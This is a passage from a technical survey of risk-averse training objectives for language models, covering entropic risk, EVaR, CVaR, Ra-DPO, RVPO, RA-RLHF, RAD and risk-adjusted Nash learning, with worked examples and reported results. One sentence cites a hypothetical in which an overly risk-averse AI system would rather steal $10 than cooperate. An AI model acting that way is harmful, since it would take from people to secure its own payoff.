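The scale of the rewards matters even within a prompt. In the earlier example of four responses, the certainty equivalent at a temperature of 0.2 was 0.35. If a new reward model doubles all four rewards and the developer keeps the temperature at 0.2, the certainty equivalent drops to 0.24 in the old units.

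Label quality can also change the scale. Suppose careful annotators prefer one response to another 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9. If a random 10% of the labels are flipped, the recorded rate falls to 86% and the fitted gap to 1.8. A developer who cleans up the labels but keeps the same temperature will unintentionally make later training more risk-averse.

Many reinforcement learning methods divide rewards by their standard deviation σ within each group of responses. The temperature is then in units of standard deviations, and the coefficient in the original units is 1/(τσ). A prompt whose responses score 0.60 and 0.61 is therefore treated the same as one whose responses score 0.1 and 1.0. FRPO does not divide by σ, so its temperature has the same units as the reward.

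In KLDPO, the scale depends on DPO's β. The margin is β times h, the shift in log-probability towards the preferred response. Near a margin of zero, the DPO loss falls by about half a unit for each unit of margin. A pair's weight is then roughly proportional to exp(−βh/(2τ)), so the coefficient of risk aversion per unit of h is β/(2τ). It is 1 for Xu and colleagues' most extreme Llama setting (β = 0.01, τ = 0.005) and 0.05 for β = 0.1 and τ = 1. Raising β to keep the model near the reference model therefore also makes KLDPO more risk-averse, although h is then smaller after training, which offsets some of the increase.

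### The axioms for convex and coherent risk measures

Financial mathematicians classify risk measures by a short list of axioms. For a measure R of losses, these are:

1. Monotonicity: if one loss is never larger than another, its risk is not larger either.
2. Translation invariance: adding a constant c to the loss adds c to the risk.
3. Convexity: the risk of a mixture wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂ is at most wR(L₁) + (1 − w)R(L₂), for any w between 0 and 1.
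4. Positive homogeneity: multiplying the loss by a positive k multiplies the risk by k.

A convex risk measure satisfies the first three, and a coherent one satisfies all four.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Convexity | Positive homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
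| Optimistic version (Dr. DPO) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Halving every loss in the earlier dataset of ten pairs halved EVaR but cut entropic risk at τ = 1 from 0.61 to 0.24, so entropic risk is not homogeneous. EVaR satisfies all four axioms because it is the largest mean loss over a fixed set of distributions. Kuhn et al. credit Artzner et al. and Delbaen with the converse, that every coherent measure has this form under a mild continuity condition.

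The small-ball approximation, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, violates monotonicity. With a multiple of 0.5, a loss that is always 1 has a risk of 1.00, but a loss that is 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise has a risk of 1.05, even though it is never larger. Training on the approximation could therefore penalise an improvement, which entropic risk never does.

### Computing risk in stages

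Because a language model generates a response one token at a time, a developer can apply a risk measure once, to the finished response, or repeatedly, at every token. Entropic risk has the same value either way if the temperature τ stays the same, which is called the tower property. If R₂ is the entropic risk of what follows the first token, then exp(R₂/τ) is the average of exp(L/τ) given that token. Averaging exp(R₂/τ) over first tokens gives the average of exp(L/τ) over whole responses.

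Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability. After A, the loss is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and after B it is always 1. At τ = 1, entropic risk is 1.43 after A and 1 after B, and the entropic risk of those two values is 1.24. Computing it directly from the final losses also gives 1.24. For CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, the two methods give different results. CVaR is 1.5 when computed directly from the final losses. In stages, it is 2 after A and 1 after B, and the worse half of those values gives 2.

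Such gaps can grow quickly with length. If CVaR covers the worst 90% of outcomes at each of 50 tokens, the implied adversary can make some responses up to 194 times as likely. A separate KL ball of radius ρ at each token allows a total divergence of up to 50ρ over the response. With entropic risk, the same temperature applies to each token and to the whole response, and the best way to continue a partial response does not depend on what might have followed a different beginning. Bhole and colleagues use the same equivalence in control problems to write a risk-sensitive objective both as a backward recursion and as one exponential average over whole trajectories. Discounting later rewards would break this equivalence because it changes the scale of the rewards from stage to stage.

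### Ra-DPO: risk at every token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, apply either CVaR or entropic risk at every token. Their method, Ra-DPO, subtracts a correction δ from the DPO margin m, so the loss on a pair is −log σ(m − δ), with

δ = β · [D(rejected) − D(preferred)]

D(response) = Σ over tokens of Φ(log(π_ref(z)/π(z)))

Here z is a next token drawn from the reference model, and Φ is the risk measure. If Φ were the mean, each term would be the KL divergence of the reference model from the trained one, and the loss would be the same as in TDPO, an earlier token-level method. A pessimistic Φ gives extra weight to tokens that training has made much rarer. Ra-DPO is therefore averse to drift from the reference model, and it does not treat a harmful response as a bad outcome if the reference model would also give it.

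Training can also reduce this first version of the loss by increasing drift along the preferred response. A second version, Ra-DPO₂, prevents this by treating the preferred response's drift as a constant.

The derivation replaces Φ(βX) with β · Φ(X), which is valid for CVaR but not for entropic risk. With the paper's β of 0.1, the exact entropic version would have a risk coefficient of 0.5 to 0.9 instead of 5 to 9. The derivation also moves a minus sign through Φ, which is valid for a mean but swaps the pessimistic and optimistic versions of a risk measure.

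In experiments on HH-RLHF with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, Ra-DPO₂ drifted less than TDPO and almost always had higher preference accuracy. When the comparison was repeated with three random seeds, drift was again lower but accuracy was only comparable, so the evidence for lower drift is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy. On AlpacaEval, Ra-DPO₂ had a length-corrected win rate of 55.7%, compared with 52.2% for the corresponding version of TDPO and 44.7% for DPO. The opponent was apparently a 12-billion-parameter open assistant, although the results heading lists a GPT-4 model. Zhang and colleagues caution that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity, because they designed it to limit drift.

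### What the objective treats as random

The exponential average can express different concerns, depending on what it averages over. KLDPO averages over preference pairs, FRPO over responses to a prompt, and Ra-DPO over next tokens. An average over annotators would express aversion to serving some of them badly.

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, average over the components of a reward, such as accuracy, completeness and formatting. Their concern is that a mean lets a high score on one component hide a failure on another. RVPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardises each component within the group, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then combines a response's M standardised scores Z into a soft minimum:

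A = −(1/k) · log[(1/M) · Σ exp(−k·Z)]

Here k is the inverse of the temperature, so a k near zero gives the plain average, which the earlier method GDPO uses, and a very large k gives the lowest score. Suppose one response scores 1.5 and −1.5 on two components and another scores 0 on both. GDPO gives both responses 0. At k = 1, RVPO gives the uneven response −0.86 and puts 95% of the weight on its weaker component.

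Every response receives all its component scores, so the variation across components is not random. The attitude is closer to what economists call inequality aversion, with equal weights on the components in place of probabilities. The order of averaging also matters. Suppose half of a model's responses score 1 for accuracy and 0 for safety, and the other half score 0 for accuracy and 1 for safety. Averaging each component over responses first gives 0.5 for both, so the soft minimum is 0.5. Taking the soft minimum within each response first, as RVPO does, gives 0.28 at k = 2. RVPO is averse to uneven scores within a response, but it weights different responses only by their probability.

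Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o mini judged the responses against 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria per prompt. They raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training and tested the models on the 5,000 questions in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The scores are averages over five runs, given for both the best and the last checkpoint in each run.

| Training objective | 7B, best | 7B, last | 14B, best | 14B, last |
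|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge (GRPO) | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Mean of components (GDPO) | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Lowest component | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO clearly beats the mean of components, especially at the end of training. Its lead over a single overall score is small at the best 14B checkpoint, 0.254 against 0.242 (standard deviations between runs of 0.017 and 0.011). The variance penalty did as well as RVPO at 7B, although it lacks monotonicity. Results depend heavily on k. In single 7B runs, the final score was 0.204 when k was raised from 0.5 to 2, but zero when it was raised from 1 to 2. On a second task, which required calling software tools in a fixed format, RVPO learned the format faster than GDPO but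 ended with about the same accuracy.

Standardising the components changes what the model becomes averse to. If one response in a group of 16 fails a criterion that the others pass, its score on that criterion is almost four standard deviations below the mean, so a rare failure gets nearly all the weight. If all 16 fail, the standard deviation is zero and the criterion provides no training signal. The training data mark criteria as essential or optional, with weights of 1.0 and 0.3 for example, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels any weights applied beforehand.

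The soft minimum cannot distinguish a component on which the model is weak from one whose judge is unreliable. When Montero and colleagues flipped half of the judge's verdicts on one criterion, that criterion's weight rose from 0.92 to 2.10 times an equal share under the strict minimum, but only from 1.01 to 1.19 under RVPO. They detected no effect on HealthBench scores, but they tested only random errors and only the 3B model.

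### A risk-averse objective and a risk-averse model

A risk-averse training objective can favour risky advice. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into one company's shares. If the reward model always scores bold advice 0.8 and scores cautious advice 0.6 or 1.0 with equal frequency, both average 0.8, but FRPO favours the bold advice because its scores are steadier. The objective is averse to low scores, and the scores need not reflect the financial risk.

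The objective should produce the corresponding choices in one setting, where the model picks a gamble, a random draw decides the payoff, and the payoff itself is the reward. The best response to learn is then the one with the highest certainty equivalent. Training on the mean would teach the model to prefer the $100 coin toss to a sure $40, while training on entropic risk at τ = $100 would teach it to prefer the sure $40. Rewards in preference fine-tuning rarely have this form.

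Researchers have instead taught models caution through the preference labels. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used several utility functions to label choices between lotteries, then trained models on those labels with the ordinary DPO loss. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices matched a risk-seeking utility on 98% of new lotteries, and two CARA utilities on 92% and 91%. The loss was the same each time, so the attitude to risk came from the labels. This attitude carried over mainly to other financial questions, with smaller changes on health, ethical and social risks. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, similarly fine-tune a model's choices towards a prescribed coefficient of risk aversion.

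Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether the effect of such training carries over to much larger stakes. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles for small prizes, with CARA choices as the correct answers, and then tested it on gambles for astronomically large prizes. The model chose the safe option 2% of the time before training, about 70% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and 52% of the time after DPO.

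Dhoot and colleagues put a description of a CARA agent in the prompt of a copy of the model. Without using labelled gambles, they then trained the original model to match the copy's probabilities on open-ended decisions. When they changed the test format, their best Qwen models made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. On Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well or better. The training also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards. More risk aversion is not always safer, because, as Thornley and MacAskill point out, an overly averse system would rather steal $10 with near certainty than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

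Models can also become cautious without being trained for caution. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) found that tuning models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. In a later version with 50 models, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) estimate that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduces its willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%.

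These studies show that training can change a model's attitude to gambles, but they do not show that a risk-averse objective does so. *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2025) noted that nobody had systematically applied risk-sensitive reinforcement learning to gambling-like behaviour in language models. The later experiments by Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues and by Dhoot and colleagues did not do so either. A direct test would be to train one model with GRPO and another with FRPO on the same prompts and rewards, then offer both the same gambles.

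## CVaR and other objectives that target the worst outcomes

CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so a developer chooses a share of the data instead of a temperature. In the earlier dataset of ten preference pairs (nine with a loss of 0.2 and one with a loss of 2.0), CVaR is 2.0 at α = 0.1, 1.1 at α = 0.2 (the average of 2.0 and 0.2), and the ordinary mean at α = 1.

### A threshold and a cap on the weights

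The obvious way to compute CVaR is to sort the losses and average the top ones, but the cut-off then moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids the sorting:

CVaR_α(L) = minimum over z of { z + (1/α) · E[max(L − z, 0)] }

Here z is a trial threshold, and the best z is the value-at-risk, the loss that a share α of outcomes exceeds. At α = 0.2 in the example, z = 0 gives 1.9, z = 1 gives 1.5, and z = 0.2 gives the minimum, 1.1. A developer can minimise over the model and the threshold together, as with the temperature in EVaR.

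CVaR is also a worst case over a set of distributions. The set holds every weighting Q that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its original weight:

CVaR_α(L) = maximum of E_Q[L] over all Q with Q(z) ≤ P(z)/α for every outcome z

To see why, take any such Q and any threshold t. Then

E_Q[L] ≤ t + E_Q[max(L − t, 0)] ≤ t + (1/α) · E_P[max(L − t, 0)]

Every threshold therefore gives an upper bound, and the best threshold gives the lowest one. The bound is exact for the Q that puts the maximum weight on every loss above the threshold, no weight on any loss below it, and the remaining weight on losses equal to it. At α = 0.2, the tenth pair gets the maximum of 0.5 and the nine tied pairs share the rest.

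If a group of users accounts for at least a share α of the data, its mean loss can't exceed CVaR at α. This cap holds even if the developer doesn't know which pairs belong to the group.

### How this differs from exponential tilting

The ties in the ten-pair dataset hide the shape of the weights, so suppose instead that ten pairs have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0.

| Loss of the pair | Weight in the mean | Weight in CVaR, α = 0.2 | Weight in entropic risk, τ = 0.5 |
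|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |

CVaR gives equal weight to every pair in the tail and none to the rest. Entropic risk gives every pair some weight, which can come arbitrarily close to 1. If the highest loss rises from 2.0 to 3.0, that pair's weight rises from 0.34 to 0.79 under entropic risk but stays at 0.50 under CVaR. A mislabeled pair whose loss keeps rising therefore can't dominate training under CVaR, although it can still have five times its ordinary weight.

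CVaR's weights depend only on how the losses rank, so doubling every loss leaves them unchanged. Under the tilt, doubling every loss raises the top weight from 0.34 to 0.55. The drawback of CVaR's stability is that the objective treats a slightly bad outcome the same as a good one if both lie outside the tail. Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat (2026) criticize CVaR for this in *Gradient-based Stochastic Optimization of Utility-based Shortfall Risk*. They prefer a family of measures, which includes entropic risk, in which the designer picks a penalty for every possible value of the outcome.

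EVaR, the worst case over a KL ball, is an upper bound on CVaR because the ball contains every distribution Q that CVaR allows. If Q never exceeds P/α, then log(Q/P) is at most log(1/α) for every outcome. The KL divergence is the average of log(Q/P) under Q, so it is also at most log(1/α), which is the radius of the ball. The ball also contains distributions that exceed P/α for some outcomes, so EVaR can be higher than CVaR. For the original ten pairs, the gap between EVaR and CVaR can be large.

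| Tail fraction α | CVaR | EVaR at radius −log α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At α = 0.2, the worst distribution in the ball gives the tenth pair a weight of 0.86, well over CVaR's cap of 0.5. Keeping EVaR low also keeps CVaR low, but it is a much stricter standard than the value of α suggests.

### Total variation mixes CVaR with the maximum loss

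Total variation measures the distance between two distributions by how much probability has to move to turn one into the other. In a total-variation ball of radius ρ, the worst distribution takes a share ρ of the weight from the lowest losses and puts all of it on the highest. What stays behind is the worst 1 − ρ of the original data, so

worst case = (1 − ρ) · CVaR_{1−ρ}(L) + ρ · (maximum loss)

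For the ten pairs at ρ = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.56. In a batch of 50 pairs with different losses at ρ = 0.2, the ten easiest pairs get no weight, the hardest gets eleven times its usual weight, and the other 39 keep theirs. Like CVaR, the formula ignores the pairs with the lowest losses, but it doesn't cap the weight on any one pair, so a single mislabelled pair can have a large effect.

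Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use this ball for reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO. At each step they solve for the worst-case weights for the batch, then take an ordinary gradient step with those weights. They trained Gemma-2B-it on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset and tested it on held-out comparisons and other benchmarks.

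| Radius ρ | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

For reward models, the gain is about as large as the standard errors (0.4 and 0.5 points), and accuracy falls sharply beyond ρ = 0.2. The paper's most striking result, a rise from 47.7 to 71.1 on one group of reasoning questions at ρ = 0.4, comes from a single run. Over five runs at that radius, the overall reasoning score averaged 52.1, compared with 66.8 for standard training.

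DPO gained more, but it also improved on Unified-Feedback, where the test data come from the same source as the training data. Protection against distribution shift wouldn't explain that improvement. The extra weight on hard pairs may instead have made training more effective. With reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples, a radius of 0.1 raised the HHH Alignment score from 66.9 to 68.1 and MT-Bench from 59.9 to 61.6. Larger radii made little difference.

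In their analysis of the batch method, Mandal and colleagues state that, for bounded losses, the worst case within a batch of n examples approaches the population's worst case at a rate of about √(log n / n). However, their proof reverses an inequality between two norms, and the result fails in simple cases. For example, if the loss is 1 for one example in ten million and 0 for the rest, the population's worst case at ρ = 0.2 is 0.2. But 99% of random batches of 100,000 contain no example with a loss of 1, so their worst case is 0. The convergence guarantees for reward models and DPO rely on this result, so they don't cover very rare high losses.

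### What training loses outside the tail

In reinforcement learning, CVaR applies to the lowest rewards. The standard gradient estimate weights each response in this tail in proportion to its reward minus the threshold, and gives every other response zero weight. Training therefore makes bad responses less likely without favouring the best ones over the merely acceptable ones.

With rewards of 0 or 1, the signal can vanish. Suppose a model solves 30% of its problems and α is 0.2. The worst fifth of its attempts are all failures, so CVaR is 0. It would still be 0 if the model solved 50% or 79%, so maximising it from this starting point would give a developer no direction. In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) call this focus on the lower tail "blindness to success", a term they credit to Greenberg and colleagues (2022).

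Noise is a related problem. A batch of 64 responses has only six or seven in its worst tenth, so the gradient is estimated from about a tenth of the data. *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (Zhou and Yuan, 2026) analysed the resulting loss of precision in portfolio choice. It assumed returns for which every measure in a broad family that includes CVaR has the same best portfolio, so the measures differ only in how accurately that portfolio can be estimated from limited data. CVaR at a single level was generally inefficient, and the best measure spread its weight over a range of levels. Language-model rewards may not behave like these returns, but the result suggests that a single cut-off can waste information even when its true optimum is the right one.

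A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of several CVaRs. Equivalently, it is an average of all the losses, weighted by rank so that a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one. The total-variation worst case is one example, since the maximum loss is the limit of CVaR as α approaches zero. Moghimi and Ku propose spectral risk measures as a remedy for blindness to success. Mean-CVaR, one of the simplest, puts some of the weight on the ordinary mean and the rest on the tail. With half the weight on the mean, the objective for the model that solves 30% of its problems improves by 0.005 for every extra percentage point solved, so the gradient is no longer zero.

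Their list also includes an exponential spectrum, which is easy to confuse with entropic risk. Its weights grow exponentially with the rank of a loss, while entropic risk uses weights that grow exponentially with the size of the loss. If the highest loss increases, its rank stays the same, so the exponential spectrum gives it the same weight as before.

### RA-RLHF and batches of hard prompts

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to RLHF in a method called RA-RLHF. Each training step works as follows:

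1. Sample a batch of prompts, generate a response to each and score the responses with a fixed reward model.
2. Keep only the responses with the lowest scores.
3. Update the model on those responses with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, including the usual KL penalty.

A schedule deals with the loss of gradient. Training starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive examples and uses the whole batch for the first steps, so that the model learns what successful responses look like. The share of responses kept then falls linearly to α and stays there. In the settings Chaudhary and colleagues compared on film reviews, it reached α only 95% of the way through training. With α = 0.4, training therefore used roughly 70% of the responses on average, which made it considerably less risk-averse than keeping 40% throughout.

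The method also ranks responses across prompts, with one response to each. The lowest scores therefore belong largely to the prompts that are hardest to answer well, so the method mostly concentrates on hard prompts. It barely addresses the case of a model that usually answers a prompt well but occasionally answers it terribly. The tests also focus on hard prompts, because they average the scores on the prompts that were most negative to begin with. In the table, higher scores mean more positive or less toxic text.

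| Task | Model | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing film reviews positively | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Completing Wikipedia comments without toxicity | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Completing RealToxicityPrompts without toxicity | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Completing film reviews positively | GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The toxicity gains are large compared with the variation across three seeds (at most 0.08). The GPT-2 result on film reviews is less certain, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The GPT-J result comes from one run that stopped after 70% of the training data.

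RA-RLHF also did better than RLHF over the full range of prompts, including easy ones. This makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from risk aversion, since a method that only traded average performance for better worst-case results would do worse on easy prompts. More risk-averse settings raised both the reward and the perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text. On film reviews, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

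These results come from two older models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), which continue a text instead of following instructions. The sentiment reward was also crude. One test prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at the acting. RA-RLHF continued by calling the acting fantastic, which improved the sentiment score but left a review that made no sense.

### One model with α as an input

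RA-RLHF needs a new training run for every value of α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes α as an input, so a user or developer can choose how cautious it should be when they use it. The objective takes the CVaR of the rewards for each prompt and then averages over prompts. Like FRPO, it is therefore risk-averse over responses to the same prompt and risk-neutral across prompts.

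The method uses the threshold formula in its reward form:

CVaR_α(R) = maximum over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − R, 0)] }

A small network, trained together with the language model, predicts the threshold η from the prompt and α. Apart from a correction for the KL penalty, each response gets a learning signal of η − max(η − R, 0)/α. With η = 0.5 and α = 0.2, rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give signals of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Responses above the threshold stay in the calculation but all get the same signal, η. Subtracting η from every signal would set the signal for these responses to zero without changing the expected update, so the formula doesn't remove blindness to success.

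The network can also learn a threshold from many prompts, whereas sorting has to estimate one from the current batch. When Liu and colleagues trained separate models at fixed values of α, the learned threshold beat RA-RLHF's selection in most cases. Training the same model on α from 0.1 to 0.9 probably also keeps the shared parameters from depending only on the worst few responses, because nearly every response affects the update at α = 0.9. The experiments don't isolate this effect, though. Training on small tails is still noisy. The paper's bounds on the gradient error grow as 1/α², where α is the lowest value used in training, so halving that value quadruples the bound.

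To feed α into the model, Liu and colleagues add five sets of adjustments to its attention layers, and a small gating network mixes them according to α. This adds about 1% to the parameters of Pythia-70M, the model in their main experiments. Writing α into the prompt of an untrained model barely worked. They trained at five values of α and tested at four values in between. The table shows the results on a safety task, measured by the CVaR of a score that is higher for less harmful responses.

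| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the tested α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single conditioned model nearly matched four separate ones, but so did the RA-RLHF model trained at α = 0.1. Its scores were within 0.06 of the conditioned model's at every risk level, less than the standard deviation of about 0.2. On this task the most cautious model was about as good as any other by every measure in the table, so there was little reason to change the risk level. The trade-off was larger for film reviews. At α = 0.8, the conditioned model scored 0.90 for positive sentiment and the model trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.79,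 although the standard deviations were 0.20 and 0.25.

Judgments of the responses by a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, broadly matched these rankings. On the safety task at α = 0.2, it chose the RA-RLHF model trained at that level over the conditioned model 56% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that the conditioned model also performed comparably to models trained for each level when they used Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

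CVaR requires a choice of α, but according to Liu and colleagues, no field that uses CVaR has a generally accepted procedure for choosing it, and studies in energy planning often just try standard values between 0.1 and 0.01. An adjustable risk setting can also make a model less careful. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers restrict the setting to a tested range in high-stakes uses and log the values used.

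### RAD and the whole distribution of costs

Safe RLHF, an earlier method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on the average harm score. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces that limit with a comparison of whole distributions of harm scores, in a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD).

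RAD compares the trained model's costs with the reference model's using first-order stochastic dominance. One model dominates another if its cost is no higher at every quantile, such as the median or the 90th percentile. A dominant model also does at least as well on every spectral risk measure. Few pairs of models meet this standard exactly, so RAD instead measures how much the trained model improves on the reference. It adds up the gaps between the two cost distributions at the quantiles where the trained model's cost is lower, and requires the total to reach a set amount, κ.

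This constraint is weaker than dominance because it ignores the quantiles where the trained model is worse. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 0, and the trained model has a cost of −25 half the time and 5 the other half. Weighted by probability, the favourable gaps add up to 12.5, which satisfies the paper's κ of 10 even though the worst half of the responses have become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee therefore includes a term for the unfavourable gaps. They say this term typically approaches zero as training converges.

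Developers can also weight the quantiles, and each choice of weights targets a different spectral risk measure. The CVaR version uses only the top tenth of costs (the paper sets α, the confidence level, to 0.9). The trained model in the example would fail this version. The exponential version includes every quantile but gives the highest cost about 20 times the weight of the lowest.

In the update, each response earns credit for every quantile that its cost doesn't exceed. The code pools responses from all processors before estimating the quantiles, which makes the estimates less noisy. With CVaR weights, all responses outside the tail earn the same credit for safety. Their helpfulness rewards still differ, and RAD averages these in the ordinary way, so a good response outside the tail still affects the update. With exponential weights, differences in cost between fairly safe responses also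 affect their safety credit.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. They used the cost model from training to measure the share of safe responses. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where GPT-4o mini chose the less harmful of two responses. The figures are percentages, averaged over three seeds.

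| Model | Safe responses | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93 | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92 | 38.0 | 22.2 | 39.8 |
| RAD, CVaR | 97 | 28.6 | 46.5 | 24.9 |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96 | 28.0 | 52.2 | 19.9 |
| RAD, power weights | 96 | 30.4 | 48.9 | 20.7 |

Before safety training, 55% of responses were safe. RAD uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Safe RLHF, but the version of RAD with equal weights did about as well as Safe RLHF. The improvement to 97% therefore probably comes from the emphasis on the tail rather than the change of algorithm, although the equal-weights result varied by 5 points between seeds.

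As its objective implies, the CVaR version had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF in the worst tenth but a higher average cost overall. Its helpfulness score from the reward model was also lower than Safe RLHF's, while the exponential and power versions scored about the same as Safe RLHF.

HarmBench is the more independent test, since neither its prompts nor its judge was used in training. All versions of RAD clearly beat the model from before safety training, with the CVaR version winning 73% of its comparisons and losing 11%. The CVaR version's lead over Safe RLHF was under 4 points, with standard deviations of 7.8 points on the wins and 6.6 on the losses, so the two may be equally safe on these prompts. The power version, which puts most of its weight on high costs but has no cut-off, has the best-supported lead, at nearly 10 points with standard deviations below 3.

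## Entropic risk and CVaR compared in one training experiment

Entropic risk and CVaR are hard to compare because most results for them come from different models, datasets and algorithms. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with both measures. They applied the measures within Nash learning from human feedback, which treats preference fine-tuning as a game between two models.

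### A game between two models

The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses B, C, D, another third rank them C, D, B, and the rest rank them D, B, C. Two thirds then prefer B to C, two thirds prefer C to D, and two thirds prefer D to B. No set of scores fits all three majorities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the inability to represent such cycles a decisive disadvantage of score-based models.

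*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the scores with P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to y′. Two models answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer, so the two payoffs add up to 1. In a Nash equilibrium, neither model can raise its payoff by changing while the other stays the same. This game has an equilibrium in which both players are the same model, and that model wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

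As in RLHF, practical versions charge each player β per unit of KL divergence from the reference model. (*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same penalised game to train diffusion models.) The equilibrium model then has a familiar form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β) / Z

Here w(y) is the average win rate of y against the equilibrium model's responses. The formula is RLHF's exponential tilt with a win rate in place of the reward. Unlike a reward, the win rate changes whenever the model changes, so training has to keep re-estimating it.

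### Replacing the average win rate

Horwitz and colleagues replace w(y) with a risk-adjusted win rate, so a response loses value if it does badly against some of the opponent's responses. In an invented example, a prompt has four possible responses. A ties with everything, while B, C and D form a cycle. The opponent gives each response with 25% probability.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Mean | Entropic, temperature 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.25 |
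|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

All four responses have the same mean win rate, so if the reference model gives each a probability of 25%, the risk-neutral equilibrium does too. Both risk measures favour A. At β = 0.1, an equilibrium under entropic risk gives A a probability of 55% and the others 15% each. Under CVaR, A gets 61% and the others 13% each.

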